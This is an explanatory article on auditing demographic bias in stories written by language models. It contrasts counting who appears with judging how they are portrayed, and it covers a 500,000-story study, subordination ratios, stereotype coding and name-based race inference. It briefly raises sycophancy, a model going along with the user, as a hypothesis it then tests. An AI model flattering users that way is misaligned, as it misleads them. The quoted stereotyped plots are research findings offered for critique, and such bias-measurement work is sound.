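# Counting who appears in stories written by language models, compared with measuring how they are portrayed

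## Two ways to measure how a group fares in generated stories

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text in reply to a request, or prompt. Many people ask them for stories, usually in short prompts. When asked for a story about a good student, a model gives the student a name, usually a gender, and often a family, home town, faith or ethnic background, none of which the prompt mentioned. Across many stories, some groups of people appear rarely or never among the characters.

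Researchers can measure how a group fares in generated stories by counting how often its members appear, or by examining how the stories describe those members and what roles they play. The two methods can give different results. One group may appear in proportion to its share of the country's population but mostly as characters who need rescuing, while another may be portrayed well but appear in only three stories out of a thousand.

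### From a short prompt to a distribution

A language model writes a story one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the software then picks one, in most set-ups partly at random. When the hero needs a name, "Sarah" may have a high probability and "Priya" a low one, and the software picks a name in the same way. A model "chooses" its characters only in this sense, which does not require any intention to include or exclude anyone.

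A single story is poor evidence of how often a model includes a group. If a group appears in one in ten of a model's stories, there is still a 35% chance that a batch of ten will contain none of its members. In a batch of 100, that chance falls below one in 30,000. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times to estimate the underlying probabilities. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,000 answers to each of 30 classroom prompts from each of five models, 150,000 stories in all. If a group is missing from 1,000 independent stories, its true rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but may still be above zero.

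Repeated sampling also shows how little a model's answers vary. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) surveys research on variation in model output, including evidence that repeated samples from one model converge on the same ideas. This convergence makes creative writing dull. It also makes some groups of people disappear, because answers to prompts that leave identity open disproportionately feature majority groups. In the extreme case, a model that always took the most likely option would turn a group with a 90% share into 100% of the characters. Dhingra treats this disappearance as a separate mechanism from stereotyping, which affects groups that do appear.

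### Representational harm, presence counts and portrayal audits

The reason for measuring how groups fare in generated stories is representational harm, which can occur without anyone being denied a job or a loan. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from allocational harm in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of software that tags photographs with descriptive words. An allocational harm unfairly deprives people of an opportunity or a resource, for example in hiring, lending or housing. A representational harm arises when a system's output affects what people understand, believe and feel about a social group, and therefore the group's standing in society. On their account, this harm affects every member of the group because it affects the standing of the group as a whole.

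Katzman and colleagues distinguish four types of harm that tagging software can do. It can reify a group by treating the group's boundaries as natural and fixed. It can stereotype a group, as when it tags female doctors as nurses, or demean one, as when it tags a religious group's wedding clothes as a costume. It can also erase a group, for instance by having tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Vassel and colleagues use a shorter list for stories: erasure, stereotyping, and subordination, which means placing a group in a lower-status position.

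For stories, a presence count is the share of characters, or of stories, that researchers code as belonging to a group. It means little without a reference distribution to compare it with, which may come from a census or labour statistics, or may give every group an equal share. The representation ratio is the group's share of the characters divided by its share in the reference distribution. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal, 0.5 that the group appears half as often as the reference predicts, and 2 that it appears twice as often. A count that is zero or below the stated reference is an omission. People who call the absence "erasure" are also judging it to be harmful.

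A portrayal audit starts with the members of the group who appear in the stories. Researchers may record who gives or receives help, who holds authority, or which adjectives appear near the group's names. They usually express the result as a rate among the group's own characters, whereas a presence count is expressed as a share of all characters. Because the denominators differ, either figure can change while the other stays the same.

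Counts and audits can each provide evidence of both erasure and stereotyping. Katzman and colleagues sorted the measurements used on image taggers into five families and found that each family could be used to detect all four harms, so nobody can infer from a researcher's method which harm the researcher had in mind. The same is true of stories. A low count of women among fictional engineers may be evidence of a stereotype about engineering. Vassel and colleagues cite psychological research on Native Americans in which erasure includes more than absence, because romanticized, one-dimensional images crowd out the variety of present-day Indigenous life. Only somebody who examines the portrayals would notice this kind of erasure.

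### Open-ended and identity-specified prompts

Researchers first have to decide whether the prompt will name the character's group. An open-ended prompt asks for a story or biography without saying which group the character belongs to. Vassel and colleagues used open-ended prompts and describe the models as "free to choose". One prompt asks for a story of at most 100 words about "an American student who excels in science class". Another asks for a star student who mentors a struggling one, which gives the model two roles of unequal standing to fill. An identity-specified prompt names the group, as in a request for a story about a Muslim woman.

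Only open-ended prompts can reveal whether a model leaves a group out. If a researcher asks 1,000 times for a story about a Muslim woman, nearly all the stories will include one because the prompt requested it, even if the model never introduces Muslim characters unprompted.

Identity-specified prompts let an auditor generate as many stories about a group as needed, whereas a group that appears in only four of 1,000 open-ended stories gives the auditor almost nothing to study. But the requested stories may not resemble those four. Naming an identity makes it central to the request, so the reply may well dwell on it in a way that a story whose heroine happens to be Muslim would not.

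Whether a prompt is open also depends on the attribute being studied. The science-class prompt leaves race and gender unstated, so counts of either are informative. But it specifies the character's nationality and makes the character a student, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a model underrepresents Canadians or pensioners.

### The same distinction in research on television

Communication researchers were asking both whether groups appeared in stories and how they were portrayed decades before language models could write them. In 1972 George Gerbner wrote of television drama that "representation in the fictional world" signifies social existence, and that "absence means symbolic annihilation". He and Larry Gross repeated the point in 1976, and some accounts date the term from then. In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman broadened the term in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women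 by the Mass Media* to include condemnation and trivialization as well as absence.

Tuchman begins with counts of television characters. Men made up 68% of the characters in prime-time drama in 1952 and 74% in 1973. Women were therefore 26% of characters in 1973 but 51% of the American population, which gives a representation ratio of about 0.5. She then turns to how the women who did appear were portrayed. About half of soap opera characters were women, so a count would have shown little underrepresentation. Yet in the hospital serial *The Doctors*, male physicians performed surgery while their female colleagues mostly pulled case histories from filing cabinets or filled in forms.

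The wider definition uses one term for both absence and belittling treatment, so a reader cannot tell from the term which one a researcher found, and the two need different remedies. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Window Dressing on the Set* (1977) had reported separately that television under-represented women and minorities and that it continued to stereotype those it showed.

Later researchers coded presence and portrayal separately. *The presence and portrayal of social groups on prime–time television* (2002) covers all the prime-time dramas and comedies that the major American networks broadcast in 1999. Women, children, older adults and Latinos were under-represented, and men were over-represented. Older characters, Latinos and men scored somewhat lower on a separate measure of portrayal, which combined attractiveness, quality of dress, personality and function in the story.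 Women did not score lower on that measure, although they appeared too rarely.

Tukachinsky, Mastro and Yarchi (2015), in *Documenting Portrayals of Race/Ethnicity on Primetime Television over a 20-Year Span*, coded the ethnicity of 2,575 regular characters in 345 popular shows, then rated the minority characters on five scales, including likability, moral disposition and professional status. They also summarize earlier counts, in which Black characters made up 14–17% of the prime-time population, compared with about 13% of the country's, but were concentrated in sitcoms and crime dramas. In those counts, Asian Americans were 3% of characters and 5% of the population, but often had high status when they did appear. Native Americans were 0–0.4% of characters and about 1% of the population.

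Tukachinsky and colleagues note that researchers had often left Asian and Native Americans out of their quantitative analyses because so few of them appeared. If a group appears too rarely, researchers cannot measure how it is portrayed unless they can get more material. The study also compared the programmes with national surveys from 1988 to 2008, and both the number of minority characters and the quality of their portrayal helped predict White Americans' racial attitudes. These data cannot prove that television shaped those attitudes, but they give some reason to measure both how often groups appear and how they are portrayed.

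### An invented example

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and two models, A and B, each write 1,000 stories from the same open-ended prompt. Every story has one main character. Researchers classify that character by group and note whether the character is the person being helped.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories whose main character belongs to the group | 40 | 100 |
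| Presence count | 4% | 10% |
| Representation ratio | 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.4 | 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1.0 |
| Stories in which that character is the person being helped | 30 | 75 |
| Portrayal rate | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 75 ÷ 100 = 75% |
| Stories in which that character has another role | 10 | 25 |

A researcher who only counts appearances will report that model B has closed the gap, while one who only audits portrayals will report no difference between the models. Both are right, but neither reports that the number of stories in which a member of the group needs help rises from 30 with model A to 75 with model B. Someone who reads all of B's stories will see that scene two and a half times as often as someone who reads all of A's, and will also see 25 members of the group in other roles, up from 10.

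Whether B is an improvement depends on how the harm works, which can't be determined from these figures. If every additional subordinate portrayal does some damage, B may well be worse, even though its ratio is perfect. If the damage comes from the proportion of portrayals that are subordinate, the two are equal on portrayal and B is better on presence. If what matters is that readers come across some members of the group who are not in difficulties, B is plainly better.

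The 75% also has to be compared with the rate for other groups. If main characters from every other group are the person being helped just as often, the prompt produces stories about people in need, and this group isn't being treated differently. If the rate for everyone else is 30%, the disparity is large. The 75% is less certain for A than for B because it is based on fewer stories. By the standard approximation, A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, and B's from about 67% to 83%.

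A third model, C, includes no members of the group in 1,000 open-ended stories. It therefore produces no subordinate portrayals, and its portrayal rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). An auditor who looked only at portrayals would find nothing to object to. C might even write respectable stories about the group when a prompt names it, so only the open-ended count would show the omission.

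## Who appears and who needs help in half a million American stories

The invented models A and B differed in how often a group appeared but not in how often its members needed help. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, measured both in 500,000 stories by real models. They used five models available to the public in 2023: ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 from Anthropic, Llama 2 from Meta and PaLM 2 from Google. Between August and November of that year, they sent each model 100 prompts, 1,000 times each, at the default settings. Every prompt asked for a story of 100 words or less involving an American, and none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. The same four people wrote the classroom study by Vassel and colleagues, and this larger study adds stories about work and private life.

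### Two versions of every scene

The 100 prompts consist of 50 scenes, each written in two versions. In the power-neutral version, nobody depends on anybody else. In the power-laden version, one character helps, instructs, judges or pays for another. The researchers call the first character dominant and the second subordinate.

| Domain | Power-neutral example | Power-laden example |
|---|---|---|
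| Learning (15 school subjects) | A student who excels in history class | A star student who mentors a struggling student in history class |
| Labour (15 occupations) | A lawyer who finds time for unpaid cases | A lawyer who wins a case for a defendant in need |
| Love (20 scenes with partners, friends or siblings) | Two siblings who go shopping together | A person who pays the bill while shopping with a sibling |

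The neutral and power-laden prompts differ in more than power. Neutral prompts about school and work describe a single character who is good at something, so a low count in those domains means that a group seldom appears as a successful main character. It doesn't measure how often the group appears among classmates or customers. Neutral prompts about love describe two characters in interchangeable positions and mention no achievement. The power-laden prompts use the word "American" for the dominant character but give no nationality for the subordinate one, which mattered when researchers later counted foreigners in the same stories.

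Shieh and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract each character's name and every gendered word, such as "she", "Mr" or "they", from the half a million stories. At first it missed about a fifth of the gendered words and had particular trouble with singular "they", which would have led to an undercount of non-binary characters. The researchers trained it further on 150 hand-labelled stories. On a separate test set of 4,600 stories, it then found 97.0% of the gendered words and 99.3% of the names, and about 98% of what it extracted was correct. For race, they relied on first names and counted each one fractionally. Each Maria, for example, adds 0.723 to the Latino total because 72.3% of the people with that name in their data identify as Latino.

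### Who appears when nobody depends on anybody

For the presence count the researchers used only the power-neutral stories. In symbols, their representation ratio is:

Representation ratio = p(group) ÷ q(group)

The share p comes from the stories and q, for most groups, from the American census.

White people are about 59% of the population, but White characters made up between 71.0% (ChatGPT 3.5, learning) and 84.1% (PaLM 2, love) of the total, depending on the model and domain. The highest share for any other group was 13.2%, for Latino characters in Claude 2.0's love stories, though Latinos are 19.1% of the population. Each group's share of characters was also divided by its share of the population, and the median ratio across the five models was taken in each domain. For White characters, the medians ranged from 1.25 in learning to 1.34 in labour. For the other races, they ranged from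 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters to 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, both in labour. The love prompts mention no achievement, yet they produced the highest White share, so the models' choice of whom to cast as high achievers cannot fully explain the shortfall of other groups.

Women appeared slightly more often than expected from the reference, with a median ratio of 1.07, and were especially common among the students, except in ChatGPT 4's stories. Non-binary characters had a median ratio of 0.10 and made up less than 0.5% of characters in every model's stories except ChatGPT 3.5's. In that model's stories about learning, they were over-represented despite the low median, at 3.9% of characters, more than twice their share in the reference survey. Fewer than 3% of the stories about couples had two women, two men, or a non-binary partner. The median ratio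 was 0.28 for couples of two women and 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people.

The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders overstates their presence in the stories. The models produced almost no names that belong to Pacific Islanders more than 24% of the time, so the ratio is largely a sum of small fractions of names that mostly belong to other people. The researchers searched all 500,000 stories for "Native Hawaiian", "Pacific Islander", "Samoa" and "Chamorro" and found no character described by any of these words.

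Nearly all the differences from the reference are statistically significant at p < 0.001. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain them. The tests do not measure how much the ratios would change with a different set of 50 scenes.

### The same names in the dependent role

Names that had been rare became common when a story needed a second character who depended on the first. The table gives name counts from the classroom stories of all five models combined. Each role column covers 75,000 stories, and the last column is the number of struggling students with that name divided by the number of star students with it.

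| Name | Neutral: excels in class | Power-laden: star student | Power-laden: struggling student | All three roles | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 28,563 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 14,159 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 14,494 | 37.3 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 2,233 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 260 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | 134 | undefined |
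| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 | 0.40 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 1,429 | 0.002 |

The excelling student is named Maria in 0.7% of the neutral stories, and the struggling student is named Maria in 18% of the power-laden ones. In the neutral stories, John appears nearly eleven times as often as Maria. Pooling all the classroom stories hides this gap, because together they contain 14,494 Marias and 14,159 Johns. An auditor who saw only those totals might conclude that the models use a typically Latino name as readily as a typically White one.

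The effect on the group's presence count is just as large. With fractional counting and every character in the denominator, the Marias contribute about 0.5 percentage points to the Latino share of characters in the neutral stories and about 4.7 points in the pooled stories. Most of that gain comes from students who need help. Among the struggling students alone, Maria and Juan bring the Latino share to nearly 16%, not far short of the census figure. Pooling would therefore let frequent appearances in the weaker role make up for absence everywhere else, and the total would move closer to the census figure without any additional Latino main characters. Shieh and colleagues kept the omission visible by restricting the representation ratio to neutral prompts.

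They measured the imbalance between roles separately:

Subordination ratio = p(group | subordinate role) ÷ p(group | dominant role)

The vertical bar means "among characters in". A value of 1 means that the group has the same share of both roles. This is a portrayal measure because it concerns what members of a group do in the story, but it can be calculated from two presence counts without anyone reading the wording. It doesn't include a census figure, so a group with 0.2% of the dominant roles and 0.2% of the subordinate ones would score 1 despite being almost absent.

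A group can have a high ratio even if readers rarely see it struggling. Ahmed never appears as a star student, so his ratio has no finite value, but only about one in 560 of the power-laden classroom stories features a struggling Ahmed. More than one in six features a struggling Maria, whose ratio is extreme partly because the name is so common in the weaker role.

Whether a group is dominant or subordinated depends on the domain. White women were dominant in all five models' classroom stories, with a median subordination ratio of 0.25, and White men were dominant in all five models' workplace stories, with a median of 0.69. At least one of these two groups was dominant in every combination of model and domain. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues report large differences among Asian characters that averaging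 over domains or genders would hide. Asian women had a ratio of 0.45 in learning, 2.18 in love and 3.75 in labour. Asian men had ratios of 7.70 in learning, 1.46 in love and 0.86 in labour, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Women of all races taken together were generally dominant in learning, and this held in every school subject, including mathematics, where a common stereotype would predict the opposite.

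These figures also depend on each model's habit of reusing a few names. Across all three domains, Maria is the subordinate character 20,106 times, and about four-fifths of those stories come from PaLM 2 and Llama 2. ChatGPT 4 contributes only 414, but it gave the name to just 53 dominant characters. All 1,251 star students called Amari, a name that mostly belongs to Black people, come from PaLM 2, which otherwise rarely used distinctively Black names for dominant characters. Some typically White names also went mostly to subordinate characters. PaLM 2 gave the name Mary to 8,155 subordinate characters and 1,636 dominant ones, and Claude 2.0 gave James to 3,759 and 652. A single name can therefore reflect a model's stock choice for the second character in a scene. The evidence about race comes from the pattern across many names. Nearly every distinctively Latino, Asian, Black or Middle Eastern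 name appeared more often in the subordinate role, while some White names appeared more often in that role and others in the dominant one.

### Where a ratio of 1,308.6 comes from

Fractional counting gives every group a small share of each Sarah and John, so the ratio for Latino characters partly reflects the roles of characters whom few readers would take to be Latino. The researchers wanted to know how the ratios changed as names became more distinctive. Keeping only names above a fixed cut-off, such as 60% likelihood, would have been arbitrary and would have treated groups unequally, because some groups share more first names with White Americans than others do.

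Their solution was the median racialized subordination ratio. For one race and one gender, they kept only characters whose names exceeded a likelihood threshold t for that race, and computed the subordination ratio for those who remained. They repeated this for every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and took the median of the results:

Median racialized subordination ratio = median over t of [p(race | subordinate, gender, likelihood > t) ÷ p(race | dominant, gender, likelihood > t)]

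The researchers calculated the ratio separately for men and women of each race, in three domains and five models, which prevents a difference between genders from being mistaken for a difference between races. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters leaned towards the subordinate role in 104 of 120 combinations, and White characters did in one of 30. The models produced too few distinctive Pacific Islander or Native American names for the calculation, so this part of the audit leaves out the groups with the most complete omission.

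Some of the ratios are very large, including 1,308.6 for Latino men in Claude 2.0's classroom stories, 352.2 for Asian women in the same model's workplace stories, and 350.7 for Middle Eastern men in PaLM 2's workplace stories. The study's headline claim that minority characters are up to thousands of times more likely to appear in a subordinate role than in a dominant one is based on ratios like these.

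A ratio this large can arise only when almost nobody from the group has the dominant role. Claude 2.0 wrote 15,000 stories with a star student and a struggling one. Since no group can have more than 100% of the subordinate roles, a ratio of 1,308.6 means that distinctively Latino men had at most 11 of the 15,000 dominant ones (0.08%), and probably only one or two. Across all three domains, the model used the name Juan for 1,380 subordinate characters and one dominant character. (Shieh and colleagues' 2025 AIES extended abstract describes all of these characters as students, but the count also includes workplace and relationship stories.) One more dominant Juan would have cut the name's ratio from 1,380 to 690, while one more subordinate Juan would have raised it only to 1,381.

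The 95% interval for Juan is correspondingly wide, from about 190 to about 9,800 by the standard method for such ratios, which the study also uses. Pooling the seven most common Latino men's names in Claude 2.0's stories gives 3,222 subordinate characters and 12 dominant ones, a ratio of about 270, with an interval from roughly 150 to 475. Taking a median over thresholds does not remove the problem, because it discards an outlier at one threshold, but the denominator is tiny at most thresholds when the group is nearly absent from dominant roles.

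Ratios are also a problem for names that never occur in one of the roles, because calculating them can mean dividing by zero. When plotting individual names, the researchers applied Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number, conventionally one, to each count. Adding one would change Ahmed's classroom counts from 134 and 0 to 135 and 1, a ratio of 135. That ratio depends on how many stories the researchers collected. With ten times as many stories, and still no star student called Ahmed, it would be about 1,340 even though the model had not changed. The direction of the imbalance is beyond reasonable doubt, but the difference between a ratio of 300 and one of 1,300 is weak evidence of which group fares worse. The underlying counts are easier to interpret.

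### What the coded stories add

Role counts ignore wording, which also affects how characters are portrayed, so Shieh and colleagues read stories that contained the most common distinctive names. For groups without distinctive names, they searched the whole collection for words such as "Inuit", "Native American", "gay" and "transgender". They looked for three stereotypes. The "perpetual foreigner" is a member of an ethnic minority portrayed as an outsider in American society. The "white savior" is a well-meaning White character who rescues people of colour who seem unable to help themselves. The "noble savage" is an Indigenous person portrayed as simple, pure and rooted in the past.

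Two of the researchers coded 24 stories, three from each category, and initially agreed on 75% of their judgements. Most disagreements arose because a story fitted more than one stereotype, and they reached consensus once they allowed several labels per story. They then grouped similar stories and took their published examples from the largest group for each identity.

In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and struggles in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language, until John tutors her. ChatGPT 4 wrote about Ahmed, a "cantankerous" engineering student from Cairo whose English is poor and whose grades improve with Charlie's help. In a PaLM 2 story, John teaches his grateful new colleague Priya, from India, how Americans work. In another Claude 2.0 story, Jamal is an unemployed father of three, and a social worker called Sara finds him food and help with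 his bills. The plots show why these characters need help, which the subordination ratio does not measure, and the reason given is often their foreign origin.

Twenty-four stories can show that such plots exist, but they are too few to estimate how many of the 500,000 follow them. The coded categories also covered only minority groups. Without a matching sample of struggling characters with names like Jake and Emily, nobody can tell how much of the condescension comes from the character's ethnicity and how much from a prompt that asks for a rescuer and someone to rescue.

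The keyword searches are better evidence on this point because they cover every story containing the word. Only 13 stories mention an Inuit character, and in 12 of them that character is a sick patient. "Native American" occurs in 109 stories, and in 68 of those it refers to a topic that a class is studying. In the love domain, Native American characters hold the dominant role 19 times and the subordinate role eight times, but in 18 of the 19 dominant portrayals the character is teaching a friend or partner an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. The researchers connect this to work on images of Native Americans as "frozen in time". A count of roles alone would miss this pattern and suggest that these characters fare well.

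The search found only a dozen stories with gay or transgender characters, most of them about someone who has lost their home after coming out. One comparison does include a baseline. Non-binary characters called Alex appear in 32 stories about money between partners and depend on the other person in all of them. In 14,282 stories about a financial imbalance between a man and a woman, the man has the stronger position in 66.4%. Even if Alex were the dependent partner at that rate, 32 out of 32 would be very unlikely, although the pattern for a single name may again come from a stock plot.

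The researchers did not show the generated stories to anyone, so they did not measure an effect on readers. They infer harm from psychological experiments, such as those on stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group lowers their test performance.

### Counting foreigners in the same stories

A character's origin is central to many of these plots, but the original study did not count nationalities. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) counted them in the same 500,000 stories for *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*. Monroe-White and Shieh worked on both studies. The team was interested in nationality partly because the US Department of Homeland Security had run a pilot project that used generative AI to simulate refugees, so that immigration officers could practise interviews.

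A country's name in a story may describe a restaurant or a holiday, or be part of a name such as Michael Jordan. When the researchers matched country names and assigned them to the second character, they were right only 59% of the time. So they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini to decide which character, if any, a nationality describes. On 611 hand-labelled examples, 98% of its attributions to the second character were correct.

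Among the power-neutral stories, 11,830 mention a country other than the United States, but only 210 use it to describe a character. The others mostly concern food, languages and travel. Nguyen and colleagues report the 210 as 1.8% and contrast it with the 14.3% of the American population born abroad. But the 1.8% is a share of the stories that mention another country, and 210 is 0.08% of all 250,000 neutral stories. Even the 0.08% is not strictly comparable with the census figure, because a character could be an immigrant without the story mentioning it. Still, the models almost never gave a main character an explicit foreign background.

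In the power-laden stories, the nationality describes the subordinate character 8,919 times and the dominant one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. The researchers call these characters over-represented in subordinate roles, which is true relative to dominant roles. But 8,919 is only 3.6% of the 250,000 power-laden stories, a quarter of the foreign-born share of the population. Part of the imbalance may come from the prompts, which specify an American doctor and "a patient in need". Stating only one character's nationality could easily lead a model to make the other character foreign.

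Few foreign or foreign-descended characters have dominant roles. Of those who do, 42% have Italian origins, and nearly all of these are teaching someone to cook. None have origins in an African country. Among subordinate characters, the most common countries of origin are Mexico (18.4%), France (12.4%) and India (12.2%).

Nguyen and colleagues also examined which scenes each country's characters appear in. The prompts contain 150 roles, of which 50 are neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate. They calculated how each country's characters were distributed over these roles, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar distributions. The algorithm used no information about geography or the wording of the stories. They measured the variety of each group's roles by entropy, which is highest when characters are spread evenly over all 150. The last column below converts entropy into the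 number of equally common roles that would give the same value.

| Countries in the group | Commonest role | Share of the group's characters | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
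| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| Fourteen countries, including France, Italy, Japan, Canada and Brazil | Friend who learns a life skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

Characters in the same subordinate position can be portrayed very differently. A French character is typically a friend learning poker, while a Guatemalan one is typically a patient in a makeshift clinic. A single subordination ratio for all foreigners would not distinguish the two. But varied roles do not guarantee respectful portrayal. The group with the most varied roles is also the one whose characters most often struggle at school, and in one of its stories a man orders his Chinese wife to do the chores.

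### Replacing the word "American"

These results leave open whether the models favour Americans or favour whichever nationality the prompt names. Language models are known to go along with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If sycophancy explained the results, a prompt about a star student from Iran should produce struggling foreigners for the Iranian to help.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. In the 50 power-laden prompts, they replaced "American" with "from" and the name of each of 195 countries, including the United States. They generated 30 stories per prompt, or 1,500 for each country and 292,500 in all.

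Foreigners in need nearly disappeared. Only 172 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and it was always the subordinate character. The United States accounted for 21 of these stories, more than any other country, and the Netherlands was next with six. In the same model, such characters appeared in 1.4% of stories with an American helper and about 0.05% of stories with helpers from the other 194 countries combined, a roughly 27-fold difference. This is strong evidence against simple sycophancy. Real immigration rates do not explain the gap well either, since Canada and Australia have a larger share of foreign-born residents than the United States, but neither produced more than six such stories.

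The numbers behind this contrast are small, and the method undercounts because it detects countries and nationalities but not cities. It misses a student "from Cairo", for example. The experiment also had no power-neutral prompts, so it can show who receives help but provides no new evidence about whether a group is missing from stories in which nobody needs help.

Portrayals still differed when characters were put in the stronger role. The researchers compared stories about "Global Majority" countries, defined as the members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of developing countries, with stories about all other countries. Phrases much more characteristic of the Global Majority stories included "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling", while those much more characteristic of the other stories included "final exam", "semester end" and "clear explanations". In one story,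 an insurance agent in Kabul explains his product in a place where insurance "was a foreign concept to many".

Some of these differences are harmless, since mangoes grow in many of these countries. The differences in school vocabulary are harder to dismiss, because every country received the same 15 classroom prompts. The researchers sorted the top phrases into themes by hand and do not report how many stories contain them, so the size of the difference is unknown. Still, the prompts had already fixed who appeared and in what role. A count of who appears as the star student would therefore have shown no difference between Iran and Canada, and only an analysis of the wording could show that the stories differed.

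### What carries over to later models

Newer models have replaced all five from 2023, and companies have withdrawn many of them, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. GPT-4.1 Nano is no longer current either, but it gives one point of comparison. It put a foreign subordinate in 1.4% of its American stories, less than half the older models' rate of 3.6% in the 250,000 power-laden stories. Nguyen and colleagues give the older rate as 1.8% and conclude that the change of model made little difference, but they divided 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, half of which had no subordinate character. The change in wording from "American" to "from the United States" may account for some of the drop. The direction stayed the same, with all 21 foreigners in the newer model's American stories in the weaker role.

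The names have changed more visibly. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four models that were current that spring. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, with little difference between models. The words include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. They are uncommon in published literature and in the text from which models first learn, but they occur in preference data, the much smaller sets of rated answers that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. A small change in such data might therefore alter which names a model favours, which would also alter any presence count based on names. The tallies for Sarah, John and Maria describe the models of 2023, and an auditor who wants to know whom a later model leaves out has to collect new power-neutral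 stories from it.

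## Turning first names into counts of race

Shieh and colleagues studied half a million stories that seldom mention anyone's race, so they derived their racial presence counts from first names. They used a language model to extract the names, looked up the racial make-up of people with each name in reference tables, and added up the fractions.

### From stories to name tables

The extracting model was told to return the character's name from each story, or "Unspecified" if there was none. A program then discarded any name that was not in the story, because language models sometimes invent names. After extra training, the model missed fewer than 1% of names, so extraction adds little error.

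The US census publishes the racial make-up of surnames but not of first names, and 90.9% of the models' answers used first names alone. So the researchers used Florida's voter rolls from 2017 and 2022, in which voters state their own race. The rolls contain 27,420,716 entries and 447,170 different first names. Florida has only about 22 million residents, so many voters must appear in both years. White people make up 63.9% of the entries, compared with 59.3% in the researchers' census figures and 82.3% in an alternative table based on mortgage applications.

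The voter rolls have no category for Middle Eastern and North African people, and they combine Pacific Islanders with Asians. For these two groups the researchers used 706,165 Wikipedia biographies of living people and treated country of origin as a substitute for race. They counted 26,738 people from a list of countries running from Algeria to Yemen as Middle Eastern or North African, and 2,797 people from a list of Pacific countries and territories as Pacific Islanders. The Pacific list includes Fiji, Samoa and Guam but omits Hawaii, although the category is called Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Many of the name shares for this category depend on one or two biographies, because the 2,797 people have 1,808 different first names.

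### The arithmetic of Sarah and John

Just as each Maria adds 0.723 to the Latino total, every name adds its share for each race. Fractional counting then averages these shares over all the named characters:

Group's share of characters = sum of the characters' name shares ÷ number of named characters

Suppose a set of stories contains only Sarahs and Johns, in equal numbers. The study's name tables put Sarah at 83.1% White and John at 88.0%. The White share of the characters is (83.1 + 88.0) ÷ 2 = 85.55%, which leaves 14.45% non-White. (The study's main text gives Sarah 74.9%, which would make the set 18.6% non-White, but in the tables that figure belongs to Sara without an "h".)

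Non-White people are about 41% of the American population, so these stories would have a representation ratio of about 0.35 for all non-White groups combined. The ratio can't fall to zero as long as a model uses common names. The highest White share in the study, 84.1% for PaLM 2's stories about love, is close to the share for stories in which every character is named Sarah or John. PaLM 2's love stories may therefore have almost no characters whom readers would take to be non-White, so fractional counting probably understates the omission.

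Spelling can also change the counts, even when few readers would notice the difference. Claude 2.0's power-neutral stories include 9,974 characters named Sara. If all of those names had been spelled Sarah, the measured White share of characters in those stories would have been more than a percentage point higher.

### How a group can score 0.66 without appearing

Pacific Islanders are such a small group that small fractions of other people's names can give them a ratio of 0.66 in the labour stories. The study puts them at 0.4% of the population, so that ratio requires only 0.66 × 0.4% = 0.26% of characters, or about one in 380.

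Common names alone can add that much. In the Wikipedia collection, 2,797 of the 706,165 people (0.4%) come from the Pacific list, and some of them have names that are also common in the United States. If 26 in every 10,000 people called John were on that list, each fictional John would add 0.0026 of a Pacific Islander to the count, and 15,000 Johns would add 39. An addition of this size can be nearly the whole count for a group with 0.4% of the population, though it would be negligible for a group with a fifth.

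The ratio of 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters has a different weakness. The census figures had no such category, so the researchers used the group's share of the Wikipedia collection, 3.8%, as the reference. That collection covers people from all over the world who are notable enough for an encyclopedia. The ratio therefore means that names typical of these countries are much rarer in the stories than in Wikipedia, but it doesn't measure a shortfall from the group's share of the American population.

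### Fractions, thresholds and explicit statements

Many researchers instead assign a name to one group if that group's share of people with the name passes a threshold, and discard the name otherwise. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on 1.6 million American authors of scientific articles. Two of the team, Sugimoto and Monroe-White, later worked on the story study.

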